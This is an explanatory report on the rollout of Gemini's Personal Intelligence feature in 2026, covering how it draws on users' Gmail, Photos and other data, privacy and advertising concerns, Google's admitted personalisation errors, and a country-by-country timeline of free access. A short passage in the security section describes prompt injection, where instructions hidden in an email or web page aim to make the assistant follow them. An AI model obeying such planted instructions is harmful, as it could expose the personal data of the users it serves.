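# Free access to Gemini's Personal Intelligence after the April 2026 expansion

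## How Personal Intelligence works and who can use it

Personal Intelligence is an optional feature of Gemini, Google's AI assistant. It tailors Gemini's answers using a person's Google data, such as emails, photos and search history, and their past chats. On 14 April 2026 Google opened the feature to paying subscribers in most of the world and said on its Malaysian blog that it aimed to include free users "in the coming weeks". By late November 2026 the FAQ on Google's *Personal Intelligence* page described a beta rolling out to eligible users everywhere except Nigeria, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The FAQ listed no paid plan among the requirements. How long free users waited depended on where they lived and which Google product they used.

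Google calls users "eligible" if they meet its conditions on age, account type, country and, in some cases, subscription. Those conditions have changed several times.

### Three products and four kinds of account

Google offers Personal Intelligence in three places, and facts about one may not apply to the others. The Gemini app is the assistant itself, available on the web, Android and iOS. Gemini in Chrome puts the same assistant inside Google's web browser, where it also collects the content and address of the open tab. AI Mode is the conversational part of Google Search. It has its own settings and list of connected apps, and it had its own rollout.

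The split also affects privacy. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome but not AI Mode, so what Google may do with a person's emails depends partly on which of these products they use.

A free user has a personal Google account and no paid plan. Google sells three subscriptions, which from least to most expensive are AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra. Personal Intelligence launched in January 2026 for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. According to MacRumors' *Google's Personal Intelligence Now Rolling Out to Free Gemini Users*, free users in the United States began receiving it in the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome that March.

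Paying does not lift the other conditions. The user must be at least 18 and must sign in with a personal account. Google excludes Workspace accounts that belong to businesses, enterprises and schools, and in a March 2026 help page for the Gemini app Google also ruled out supervised accounts, the kind that parents manage for children. (Confusingly, "Google Workspace" is also Google's label for the bundle of Gmail, Calendar, Drive and similar services that a personal user can connect. The exclusion concerns the type of account, and a personal user's Gmail works fine.)

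### From opt-in to answer

In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026), Josh Woodward, a Google vice president whose job includes the Gemini app, introduced the feature with a story about buying tyres. Standing in line at the shop, he realised he did not know the tyre size for his family's 2019 Honda minivan, so he asked Gemini. It gave him the size and suggested one set of tyres for daily driving and another for all weathers, with ratings and prices, referring to family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos. At the counter he needed his number plate. Gemini read it from a picture in Photos and identified the van's exact trim by searching Gmail.

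Connections are off by default, so none of this works until the user opts in. A card in the Gemini app lets them connect all, some or none of the available apps. Most of the switches control a group of apps. By November 2026 Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* listed six connections: Workspace, Search services (which include Maps and Shopping as well as Search), Photos, YouTube, Contacts, and Wallet, Google's app for payment cards and passes. Workspace is a single connection, so a user who gives Gemini access to their Gmail also gives it access to their Drive files and calendar. The connection also covers whatever they add to those services later.

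Several other settings have to be on too. The March help page required Keep Activity, which saves a user's Gemini chats to their account. Personalisation from Search data needed Web & App Activity, and personalisation from YouTube needed YouTube History. For Photos, the user had to turn on Face Groups (which sorts pictures by the faces in them), pick out their own face, and let Google estimate missing locations. Woodward advertised a setup that takes "a single tap", but anyone who had switched these settings off would have needed more steps.

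After that, according to Google's FAQ, Gemini analyses each new prompt and the user's context to decide whether custom instructions, past chats or information from connected apps could help with the answer. Custom instructions are lasting preferences the user has written down, such as a diet or a hobby. In the tyre shop, Gemini needed only the van's model to find the tyre size, and Woodward concedes that any chatbot could have found it. Gemini needed more personal data to suggest tyres suited to where the family drives and to find the number plate, which was in a photo.

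The next step is retrieval. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a short technical paper Google published alongside the January launch, describes how it works. Gemini 3, the model series used at launch, can take in about one million tokens at once (a token is a word or a piece of one). A person's accumulated emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude, so the system cannot give the model everything. Instead, it finds the relevant pieces and gives the model only those, a method Google calls "context packing".

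Personal Intelligence finds relevant information using tool use and dense retrieval. In tool use, the model sends search requests to a separate component, the Personal Intelligence engine, which searches the connected apps. Dense retrieval represents texts as lists of numbers and matches them by meaning, so a search for "hotel" can turn up an email that only says "your stay". Venkatachary gives the example of a request for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip. The model searches recent emails for the trip, then searches past restaurant reservations for signs of what the person likes. It writes a list of recommendations based on the hotel booking, the flight's arrival time, and the person's dining history and saved places.

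The paper explains the general design but not how the engine ranks what it finds or how much personal material goes into a typical answer, and it reports no measurements of accuracy. According to the paper, personalization can slow responses. General questions get a quick, ordinary answer, while personal ones may show a "Personalizing" indicator as the model searches. Users of the slower Gemini models can press "Answer now" to shorten the wait.

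Woodward says Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the information it used so that the user can check it. If it doesn't, the user can ask for more. A user who dislikes the result can correct it in the chat or regenerate the answer without personalisation. They can also switch Personal Intelligence off for a single chat, but it comes back on by default in the next one.

AI Mode works the same way but connects to different apps. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* began in January with Gmail and Photos, and later added Calendar. On 23 November 2026, Stein (2026) announced connections to Wallet, Drive and the Gemini app in *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours*. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) reported that Wallet came first, that the other two would follow within weeks, and that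 AI Mode can read financial information from Wallet but cannot move or invest money. Google also plans to add an icon beneath each tailored answer that shows the context AI Mode used. The Gemini app has tended to get new connections sooner. For example, Schenck's *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (2026) noted that the app gained Wallet earlier that month.

### What Google trains on

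Google says Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library". In the launch post, Woodward said the company trains on "limited info", such as prompts and the model's responses, and only after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. In his example, Google's systems learn that Gemini can find a number plate when someone asks for one, but they don't learn the number itself. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* repeated the assurance in March 2026 and extended it to AI Mode.

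"Directly" is an important qualifier. Venkatachary's paper, from the same month as the launch post, says Google also trains on the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that Gemini produces from personal data while answering. According to the November help page, when an email or file is short or especially relevant to the question, "the summary may just be the email or file". The full text of an email can therefore end up in training data if Gemini used it to answer a prompt. Google says it does not feed whole inboxes into a model, but training on the full text of some emails is still more than a reader of the launch post would have expected.

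When the Gemini app's Keep Activity setting is on, Google may use saved chats, including material Gemini pulled from connected apps, to train its models, and human reviewers read some of them. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Google deletes saved activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period, but it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history.

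When Keep Activity is off, Google does not train on new chats unless the user submits feedback, but Workspace connections stop working. Under the rules of October 2026, a person therefore could not connect Gmail to the Gemini app and also opt out of training for all chats. Google stores temporary chats for 72 hours and does not train on them, but they do not include personalisation.

Free and paid users seem to get the same terms on model training. In *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026), the anoni.net community reviewed Google's help pages after a complaint on Hacker News that Google was training on paid subscribers' chats. It found that Keep Activity is on by default for adults with personal accounts, and that the pages don't distinguish between free and paid plans.

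### Objections from critics

Much of the criticism has concerned advertising. Answers in AI Mode become part of a user's Search Services History, which Google uses to personalise ads, among other things. An answer that draws on Gmail may therefore add something from Gmail to that record. In mid-2026, Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails* asked Google about this. Google spokesperson Allie Bodack replied that the company was not using Gmail data for targeted ads. Asked whether Personal Intelligence informed ads outside AI Mode, such as in ordinary searches, Bodack said "that's not the case today".

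Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that ordinary users had no clear way to learn how their emails might connect to Google's ad system. "It's unacceptable that it takes a journalist asking the company", Cohen said. Nikhil Lai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said emails would be valuable to advertisers because they reveal travel plans, purchases and life events, which Lai considers often more predictive than browsing behaviour.

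In October 2026, Sood (2026) reported in *Google makes a privacy policy exception* that Google had revised its privacy policy. The policy still rules out personalised ads based on Gmail, Drive or Photos content by default, but it now makes an exception for people who connect that content to a Google service that carries personalised ads. Sattelberg (2026), in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, took this as a sign that Google was "finally dipping into that data". Google says the exception covers only information that users choose to share, and that it does not give advertisers names or email addresses without permission. The revised policy does not prove that Google has started using data this way, but Cohen's worry looks better founded than it did in the summer.

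The exception does not apply to every product. Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* gives the example that if someone connects Photos to Personal Intelligence in Search, Search may use some of that data to personalise ads. For the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome, the privacy notice of late October says that Google does not use chats to show ads and will tell users clearly if that changes. For now, someone who wants Personal Intelligence but is concerned about ad personalisation would do better to connect their apps in Gemini and leave them disconnected in Search. Sood points out that data already in Search Services History may remain after the user disconnects an app or deletes the original email.

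Another objection is to how much Google can infer about users, regardless of how it uses the results. Fast Company Middle East quotes David Pierce of The Verge, who tried Spark, a Google agent that carries out tasks for users. From Pierce's Gmail, Spark worked out his wife's dietary preferences, his two children's exact ages and the names of his whole family, including his parents. Pierce wrote that Spark treated his data "not as something to be protected, but as something to be mined". Spark, which Google now calls Tasks in Gemini, is a separate product, but it can draw on Personal Intelligence and the same connected apps, so the objection applies to Personal Intelligence too.

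Google says Gemini is meant to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them if the user asks. This limits what Gemini brings up, but the shared data may still touch on race, religion and health. According to its help page, Google uses that data to create insights about the user's relationships and "people in your world". Those people have not opted in. The controls belong to the account holder, so a sister or colleague who appears in someone else's photos probably can't use them.

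Connecting accounts also creates a security risk. Fortune (2026) warned at launch that connected accounts could expose sensitive personal details from a user's email. Google responds that the data is already on its servers, so nobody has to send it to another company, and that it encrypts the data in storage and in transit. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping the assistant will follow them. Encryption does little to prevent this because Gemini has to read the text to do its job. Venkatachary writes that Google has increased Gemini's resistance to such attacks but gives no figures. The privacy notice warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly".

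### Errors that Google admits

In Google's launch post, Woodward warned of "over-personalization", where the model links unrelated things. In his example, Gemini might see hundreds of photos of a man on a golf course and assume that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son, who plays. The user can correct this by telling Gemini "I don't like golf".

Venkatachary's paper gives a longer list of errors. A coffee lover who asks for a trip to Australia may get an itinerary built around coffee shops, which the paper calls "tunnel vision". Someone with a marathon coming up who asks what socks to buy may hear only about running socks. Other errors come from reading the evidence too literally. The model may take concert tickets bought for a brother as proof that the buyer likes heavy metal, or recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the day after buying it. It can mistake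 a mother for a grandmother, or treat a future application deadline as past. It may also miss a divorce and suggest an anniversary dinner with the former partner.

Most of these arise because receipts, bookings and photos record what a person did but not why, so the model has to infer the reason. More data may not fix that. A second receipt for heavy metal tickets, for example, might only make a wrong inference seem better supported.

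Google recommends correcting Gemini's mistakes in the chat, but overlooked corrections are also on the list. A user who mentions that they don't usually eat steak may get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. According to the March help page, a user who wants to remove a fact altogether has to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from, since Gemini could otherwise find it again in either place. Even then, a change in a connected app may take days to show up in Gemini's answers.

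It is unclear how often any of this happens, because Google's list describes the January beta and gives no error rates. Robby Stein, the vice president who announced the AI Mode version that month, cautioned that it would not always give the best answers, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Google offers users option to plug AI mode into their photos, email*. Google still called the feature in the Gemini app a beta in late November 2026.

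## January to April 2026: from a paid US test to a promise of free access worldwide

### January: subscribers in the United States

Google launched Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app on 14 January 2026 as a beta for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, but not AI Plus subscribers, in the United States. Woodward wrote in the launch post that eligible subscribers would get access over the following week and could use it with every Gemini model they could choose. He said Google was starting with a limited group "to learn" and would "over time expand to more countries and to the free tier".

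That commitment had no date and didn't say whether other countries or free users would come first. It also didn't clearly cover free users outside the United States. On a narrow reading, Google could meet it by opening the feature to free users in the United States and to paying subscribers abroad, which it had done by the middle of April. Google didn't make a commitment that clearly included free users in other countries until April.

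Google's *Release Notes* (2026), a log of changes to the Gemini app, date the launch to 20 January, six days after Woodward's post. The gradual rollout probably explains the gap. Free users' wait is better measured from 14 January, because Woodward wrote that access was rolling out from that day.

In January, Google seems to have reserved only the deeper personalisation for subscribers. People who had already connected apps to Gemini kept those connections with what Woodward called "limited features", such as basic information retrieval. The connections lasted until the user started setting up Personal Intelligence, which switched them off and prompted the user to choose again.

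Some people with a qualifying plan weren't paying for it. In August 2025, Google offered students aged 18 and over in the United States, Japan, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil a free year of AI Pro if they signed up by 6 October. American students partway through that year presumably counted as AI Pro subscribers when Personal Intelligence launched, though Google's announcement didn't mention them.

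AI Mode and Gemini in Chrome followed separate timetables. Woodward said the feature was coming to AI Mode "soon", and Jetstream Blog's *Google AI Mode “Personal Intelligence” Now Available in Japan* (2026) dates the start of that US rollout to late January. AI Mode users also needed a paid plan for the feature at first. On 28 January, Google released a redesigned Gemini in Chrome in the United States, with a side panel and closer links to Google's apps, but the release notes entry does not mention Personal Intelligence. The rollout reached Chrome in March.

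### March: free users in the United States

On 17 March, almost nine weeks after the launch, Google dropped the requirement for a paid plan in the United States. It announced that Personal Intelligence was "available today in the U.S. for AI Mode in Search" and was "starting to roll out" to free users in the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome. Google gave little reason in the post beyond saying that people liked the tailored help and were asking new kinds of questions.

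Google used the same examples for all three products. A user could ask for a bag to go with their new shoes and get suggestions from brands they already bought, including bags with metal fittings to match gold shoes. Someone with a broken device could describe the fault without knowing the model, because the assistant could look for the model in their purchase receipts. A traveller with a layover could get meal ideas based on both gates, the walk between them and the time left before boarding.

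Free users in the United States could switch the feature on in AI Mode that day. To do so, they tapped their profile picture, chose "Search personalization" and then "Connected Content Apps", and connected Workspace and Google Photos, according to Engadget's *Google makes Gemini personalization available to free users*. Users of the Gemini app and Chrome had to wait for access. A "Personal Intelligence" entry would appear in their account menu once they had it, according to Li's *Google rolling out Personal Intelligence to free Gemini, Chrome, & AI Mode*.

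News reports conflicted on the timing. MacRumors wrote that Google was bringing the feature to "all Google Gemini users starting today", which could easily suggest that everyone already had it. Engadget reported that Google would begin the rollout to free users of the Gemini app "in the coming weeks", and Android Authority's *Google expands Personal Intelligence to everyone* said the app and Chrome versions would be "available soon". Li's report, which follows Google's wording most closely, said that AI Mode was open to all US users and that the app and Chrome versions were only starting to roll out. A free user may well not have had the feature in the Gemini app on the evening of 17 March.

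It's harder to say when that rollout finished. The release notes have no entry for it, although they do have one for 26 March, when Google let all consumer accounts import their chat history from rival assistants. On 14 April, Shopifreaks' *Google brings Gemini’s Personal Intelligence feature to India* (2026) said the feature "became available to all U.S. users in March", and Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet* (2026) said Google had expanded it to free US users "last month".

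Both are passing remarks in stories about other countries, and neither outlet says it checked whether free accounts had received the feature. At most, they show that the press regarded the US rollout as wide by 14 April, four weeks after it began. Some free users may have received it on the first day and others much later.

Google's March post covered only the United States. Engadget reported that Google planned to bring the feature to the Gemini app and Gemini in Chrome in other countries after the US rollout. Chrome required more groundwork because Google was still introducing the browser's AI features abroad. Google announced those features for India, New Zealand and Canada on 11 March, according to a list of posts on its Indian blog, *The Keyword India* (2026). That was less than a week before free users in the United States began to get Personal Intelligence.

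### April: subscribers abroad, and a promise to everyone else

On Tuesday 14 April Google opened Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app to paying subscribers in most other countries. This time the feature was also available on AI Plus, the cheapest plan, and it now worked in every language that Gemini supports. Android Authority quoted Google as promising "a broader rollout to free users coming in the next few weeks".

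This was not a precise date, as Android Authority noted, but it was much more definite than "over time". A reader in mid-April could reasonably have expected free access in May or perhaps early June. The US rollout also gave some reason to take the promise seriously, since free users there had waited about two months after subscribers and Google now seemed to be proposing a shorter wait for the rest of the world.

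Google announced the launch separately in several markets, with local examples. In its Malaysian post, Google gave the example of a family planning a school holiday trip to Penang. Gemini would put the bookings from Gmail into a timeline, find a saved screenshot of a map to a café in George Town, and suggest a place for nasi kandar (rice with curries) from a YouTube video the user had watched. The Indian example was a question about travel plans for Jaipur. *Gemini's Personal Intelligence now in the Arab World* used a new book and a travel itinerary as examples.

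The information for free users also differed between the announcements. Particle.news' *Google Expands Gemini’s ‘Personal Intelligence’ to Canada and the Arab World* covered the Canadian launch, and Business Today's *Google's Personal Intelligence rolls out to Gemini app in India* (2026) covered the Indian one.

| Where | Plans named | What free users were told | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, with exceptions | AI Plus, AI Pro, AI Ultra | A broader rollout is "coming in the next few weeks" | Android Authority, quoting Google |
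| Malaysia | AI Plus, AI Pro, AI Ultra | "we aim to bring it to our free users in the coming weeks" | Google |
| Arab world | AI Plus, AI Pro, AI Ultra | "The aim is" to reach free users in the coming weeks | Google |
| Canada | AI Plus, AI Pro, AI Ultra | Free accounts will get it in the coming weeks | Particle.news |
| India | AI Pro, AI Ultra | Google plans to bring it to the free tier in the coming weeks | Business Today |

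"Aim" is a weaker word than "coming". In Malaysia and the Arab world, Google set itself a target, and missing a target is not quite the same as breaking a promise. The press tended to lose the difference. Particle.news reported that free accounts "will gain the feature" in both Canada and the Arab world, although Google's own Arab post had only given this as the aim. Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* likewise wrote that Google "will expand the rollout to free users in the coming weeks". (Thurrott also dates the US release to March. That is when free users began to get the feature, and subscribers had already had it for two months.)

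All the versions give a timeframe of weeks, and none makes free access conditional on anything else, such as how the subscriber launch went. The promise is also fairly narrow. The Malaysian and Arab posts are about the Gemini app, which the Malaysian one specifies as web, Android and iOS, and neither offers free users anything in AI Mode or Gemini in Chrome. Personal Intelligence in AI Mode had a separate international launch in May, so a free user abroad who got it there would not have received what Google promised in April.

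The launch in Japan is the least well documented of these. Shopifreaks reported on 14 April that the feature "has also launched in Japan" and called India the latest expansion. It gave no date for the Japanese launch and didn't say which plans qualified. Some Japanese students may have had free access through Google's 2025 student offer.

### Did India's launch include AI Plus?

Business Today and Shopifreaks both wrote that the Indian launch was initially for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers. Android Authority and Thurrott, writing about the global expansion, also included AI Plus and mentioned no exception for India.

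Google published its own post, "Personal Intelligence launches in the Gemini app in India", on 14 April. It opens with the same lines as the Malaysian post, which includes AI Plus, so Google may have used one template for both countries. But the shared opening doesn't show that the later details also matched. The reports from India are evidence too, because two outlets naming the same two plans are less likely to be mistaken than one. Both may have followed what Google told people in India.

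Ten days later, Google's *Gemini Drops* (2026), a monthly round-up of new features in the Gemini app, described the rollout as being for "international Google AI plan subscribers". AI Plus is one of those plans, and India was not on the list of exceptions, so Indian AI Plus subscribers were probably eligible by 24 April. It is uncertain whether they were eligible on the first day. Google told free users in India to wait in either case, but whether AI Plus qualified affects how much they had to pay to avoid the wait.

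### How global was "global"?

The first reports listed the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as exceptions. These alone covered 32 countries (30 of them in the EEA). Android Authority called them "European markets", and Thurrott said Google was excluding them "for now".

On 15 April, CCStartup's *Gemini’s smartest feature expands globally, but not everywhere* (2026) added Nigeria and Korea to the list of excluded countries. In its round-up of 24 April, Google announced that Personal Intelligence was "going global". The exceptions, given in a footnote, covered 35 countries: the EEA, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Australia and Nigeria.

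CCStartup named Nigeria and South Korea as excluded only a day after the launch, so Google had probably excluded both from the start, and the earliest reports had given an incomplete list. Australia appears as an exclusion only in the footnote of 24 April, so Google may have excluded it from the start or only after the first announcement. Either way, an Australian subscriber who relied on the reports of 14 April would have expected the feature. Google later took South Korea and Australia off the list of excluded countries but left Nigeria on it.

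Even the footnote may have been incomplete. Arab News' *Google launches Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app across Arab region* (2026) described the launch as for subscribers "in the Arab world", and Google said in its own post that the feature was available to all subscribers there. But according to Particle.news, the launch excluded Syria, which the footnote doesn't mention, perhaps because Google was listing only exceptions among the countries where it already sold its AI plans.

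Google did not explain the exceptions in the footnote. European privacy law may explain why the EEA is excluded, and Switzerland and the United Kingdom have similar rules, but that would not account for Australia or Nigeria.

The round-up also caused some confusion about dates and accounts. Blockchain News' *Google Gemini Personal Intelligence Global Rollout* (2026) treated 24 April as the date of the announcement, although subscribers in Malaysia and the Arab world had been getting the feature since 14 April. It also said the expansion would help "enterprises" organise their work, but enterprise accounts were not eligible.

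In its round-up of 24 April, ten days after the earlier announcements, Google still described Personal Intelligence as rolling out to subscribers. It did not repeat the promise of free access or give a date for it. Other items in the post were already free, including music tracks of up to three minutes and a new Gemini app for Mac. Notebooks, a tool for organising chats and research, were also going to subscribers first. Jetstream Blog (2026) reported that Google planned to offer them to non-subscribers later.

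## From May 2026: when and where free access arrived outside the United States

Free users outside the United States first got Personal Intelligence in AI Mode, in a rollout that Google announced on 19 May 2026. The date is much less clear for the Gemini app, which was the subject of Google's April promise. Google seems never to have separately announced free access abroad in the app, and the earliest good evidence of it comes from November. There is no good evidence that free users abroad have the feature in Gemini in Chrome.

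### AI Mode opened to free users in May

Google announced at I/O, its annual developer conference, that it was expanding Personal Intelligence in AI Mode to "nearly 200 countries and territories across 98 languages", with no subscription required (*100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, 2026). Users could connect Gmail and Google Photos, and Calendar was to follow soon. By Google's count, AI Mode had more than a billion monthly users worldwide.

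The announcement does not show that Personal Intelligence had become free in the Gemini app, although it came exactly five weeks after Google told the app's free users to expect access in the coming weeks. AI Mode is a separate product, and Google listed the expansion among its Search announcements. The part of the list about the Gemini app doesn't mention free access to Personal Intelligence. It does include Daily Brief, a morning summary that needs connected apps, but Google was offering that only to subscribers, starting in the United States. A free user in Kuala Lumpur might have been able to connect Gmail to AI Mode in late May while still waiting to do the same in the Gemini app.

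Google's own pages also contradicted each other that day. TechCabal's *Everything announced at the Google I/O 2026* (2026), a guide for Nigerian readers, compared Google's blog with its subscription plans page. Google promised free access in nearly 200 countries and territories on the blog, but the plans page still listed Personal Intelligence as a US-only feature of AI Ultra, the most expensive plan. According to TechCabal, Google had published or updated both pages on 19 May.

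The plans page was almost certainly the one that was wrong. Google had dropped the paid requirement for AI Mode in the United States in March, and in April it had opened the Gemini app version to subscribers in most of the world, including those on the cheapest plan, so by 19 May "US-only, with AI Ultra" described neither product. Google probably carried over old text when it updated the page. Much of the evidence about the Gemini app comes from another Google product page, which may also be out of date.

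TechCabal's guide advised Nigerians to treat the feature as announced but not yet confirmed, and to check whether AI Mode offered to connect their Gmail and Photos. Its main text counts Nigeria among the nearly 200 countries in the expansion, but a table at the end lists the expansion as "Rolling out now (excludes Nigeria)". The table may reflect the Gemini app's list of excluded countries, which did include Nigeria, but TechCabal doesn't explain the discrepancy. It is unclear whether free users in Nigeria got the feature in AI Mode.

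It is also unclear whether free users in Europe had access. Google's list of announcements gives the figure "nearly 200" but does not name the countries, and a count that includes territories can get that high without Europe. When Google opened a different Gemini feature to free users in December, it counted 190 countries and territories even though it had left out the entire EEA. The I/O figure therefore does not prove that free users in France, for example, had access in AI Mode.

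Google announced on 19 May that the expansion was in progress, so individual users may have got access later. Few reports from outside Google cover particular countries, but Jetstream Blog reported that the AI Mode version had reached Japan.

### The Gemini app became free without a clear launch date

Google announced the April launch for subscribers market by market, but it doesn't seem to have published a dated announcement of free access in the Gemini app for India, Japan, Canada, Brazil, Malaysia, the Arab world, Australia or South Korea. This is less certain for Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the Arab world than for the English-speaking markets, because Google may have published a notice in the local language that attracted little attention.

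#### An early report from Australia

The first sign of free access came on 13 May, when Google launched Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app in Australia. Impulse Gamer's *Personal Intelligence Lands in Australia* (2026) reported that the feature was rolling out to AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, "with free users gradually gaining access".

Taken literally, this means some free users in Australia were already getting the feature in mid-May. But the article also wrongly calls the Australian launch the feature's first outside the United States, which had happened a month earlier. Much of the rest closely follows Google's announcements in other countries, including the detail about a father who goes to the golf course for his son. The corresponding sentence in Google's Malaysian post only stated an aim for the coming weeks, and Impulse Gamer may well have turned a similar statement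 about the future into one about the present. The article is good evidence that Australian subscribers got access, but weak evidence about free users.

#### What Google's overview page shows

The small print at the bottom of Google's overview page for Personal Intelligence lists the conditions of use. On 26 May, the Indian version read "Subscription and setup required". In copies of the general English version from 2 September and 28 November, the same line read only "Setup required".

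The copies don't establish that Google dropped the subscription requirement between May and September, because they differ in region as well as date. Google adapts the page to its audience. The Indian version uses British spelling and has an item on researching big purchases, while the general version uses American spelling and instead has an item about putting loved ones into new scenes, available "to eligible users in the U.S." If Google wrote the general version mainly for Americans, it would have had no reason to mention a subscription in the small print at any time after March, when free access began in the United States. An Indian copy from the autumn or a general copy from May would help to settle the matter.

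The FAQ on the same page is even less help. Its requirements in late November did not include a paid plan, but that is weak evidence that the feature was free worldwide. The Indian FAQ of 26 May had the same requirements and the same wording about eligible users, on a page that said a subscription was needed. Google evidently left the paid plan out of the FAQ even where it required one.

The free access that Business Today had reported as planned for India appears not to have arrived by 26 May. Six weeks after the April promise, Google was still telling visitors to its Indian page, in the small print, that they needed a subscription. The small print could have been out of date, as the plans page was a week earlier, but nothing else from that month suggests that free access had reached India.

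#### Why the release notes prove little

As of early August, Google's release notes for the Gemini app, last updated on 29 July, did not mention free access to Personal Intelligence outside the United States. The eight entries for 19 May cover new models, a new AI Ultra plan and connections to outside apps such as Canva, but not free access to the feature.

This evidence is limited because Google doesn't use the notes to record every change in who can use a feature. The notes include the January launch for US subscribers but not the March expansion to free users in the United States or the April expansion to subscribers abroad. Both expansions certainly began, and Google announced them elsewhere. A free launch abroad in June or July could also be missing from the notes.

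#### Free Tasks in November

The earliest reasonably good evidence of free access comes from another feature, Tasks in Gemini (formerly Spark), an agent that carries out jobs such as booking appointments and managing bills. On 17 November, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced that Tasks was now free in six countries.

らぼまる's *Google、Gemini 4 Hydrogenを無料展開 複雑タスク対応* (2026), an item on a Japanese AI news site, lists the countries as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India. It also quotes Google as saying that Gemini saves users time "by connecting to your emails, calendar, and payment methods". If free users in those countries could use Tasks as Google described it, they could let the Gemini app use their Gmail and calendar.

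That is close to Personal Intelligence but not the same, because a user can connect Gmail to Gemini without the deeper personalisation. Free Tasks might have come with only a limited connection, like the one Google let existing users keep in January.

Two further sources make this less likely. In August, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* listed Personal Intelligence, connected apps, chats and location among the agent's sources of information. On 18 November, in a report on the free rollout in India, the Hindi news site Jagran (2026) said that with Personal Intelligence, Gemini could use a person's location and calendar to handle requests, and analyse bills in Gmail to track spending and find savings.

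Jagran noted that some functions would be available only in the United States at first, such as having Gemini phone local businesses to book appointments. It did not list Personal Intelligence among them, so a reader in India would have understood that free users there could have it.

Still, Jagran described the product but did not report testing it on a free account. Google's help page also lists Personal Intelligence as one of several sources of information, so Tasks might work for someone who doesn't have it. Free users in India probably had Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app by 17 or 18 November, but the evidence doesn't prove it.

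It also does not show that their access began then. HelenTech's *Google、Gemini の「タスク」を日本など 6 か国で無料化* (2026) reported that Tasks had previously required AI Pro or a more expensive plan in Japan. Personal Intelligence had a separate requirement. Google could, for example, have opened Personal Intelligence to free users in Japan in June and kept Tasks for subscribers until November.

Free access in the Gemini app therefore probably reached India between 26 May and 17 November. The later date is 31 weeks after the April promise. The period is equally long for the other countries in the November rollout, and for Canada, Japan and South Korea, no page like the Indian one rules out an earlier start.

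#### Malaysia, Brazil and the Arab world

There is less evidence for other countries, and it comes later. At the start of December, Google extended free Tasks beyond the original six countries. Simons (2026) reports in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* that Woodward announced the feature had reached 184 more markets and attributed the expansion to new Gemini models. Kárník (2026), in *Agent Gemini Tasks je nově zdarma ve 190 zemích*, dates the announcement to the Wednesday evening (2 December).

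Simons doesn't name the 184 new markets, but a list of 190 countries and territories very likely includes Brazil, Malaysia and most of the Arab world. If so, free users there could probably use Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app by 2 December, for the same reasons as in India and with the same doubts. Syria is less certain, because Google left it out of the Arab launch in April.

Free users in Malaysia, for example, may have had Personal Intelligence since early summer, or they may have waited until late autumn. After Google's April post, the next evidence about them is a December report on a different feature, available in a list of countries that probably includes Malaysia.

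### Gemini in Chrome has no confirmed date abroad

Personal Intelligence reached Chrome later than the Gemini app, even in the United States. According to Google's help page as of 14 March, it was available only to users in the United States and not in Gemini in Chrome. The US rollout in Chrome began three days later, and other countries were to follow.

There appears to be no announcement that Personal Intelligence reached Chrome outside the United States, for free users or for subscribers. The closest is a 7 October report, *Gemini In Google Chrome Now Live On Android In India* (Kanchwala, 2026), which describes a free rollout of the browser assistant on Android phones in India. Users could summarize articles, ask questions about a page, generate images, and access Calendar and Keep, Google's note-taking app. The report does not mention Personal Intelligence.

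Free users in India had access to Calendar, so they could link at least some of their Google data to the browser, but Gemini can look up an appointment without tailoring its answers to a person's history. Auto browse, in which Gemini completes tasks on websites, had a clearer connection to Personal Intelligence. In August, Google said that Spark could draw on Personal Intelligence when it used auto browse. Kanchwala reported that in India, auto browse was only for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers.

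As late as 28 November, Google's overview page listed web, Android and iOS as the platforms for Personal Intelligence, but not Chrome. This does not settle whether people outside the United States had the feature in Chrome, because Google had started giving it to Americans there in March and the list omitted that too.

A free user in India or Canada who turned on Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app may also have it in Chrome, since both products use the same assistant and account. This is only an inference, because free access to Personal Intelligence in Chrome is not documented outside the United States, although free access to the browser assistant itself is well documented in India.

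### Australia and South Korea came off the excluded list

South Korea and Australia were among Google's exceptions for the Gemini app on 24 April. Both were still listed on 28 April in the copy of Google's FAQ in *Personal Intelligence from Gemini*, an entry in ustack.app's software directory.

Australia gained access with the launch of 13 May. Google must have removed South Korea from its list of exceptions in the four weeks before 26 May, because its Indian page of that date no longer included the country. Subscribers in both countries therefore became eligible. Free users did not get access straight away, except perhaps in Australia, if Impulse Gamer's wording was accurate.

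After that, the list of exceptions stayed the same. Google's pages from May, 20 August (a Canadian version), 2 September and 28 November all listed the EEA, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. These are 33 countries, two fewer than in April. Google excluded paying subscribers there as well as free users, so a person in Germany or Nigeria could not get Personal Intelligence in the Gemini app by buying a plan.

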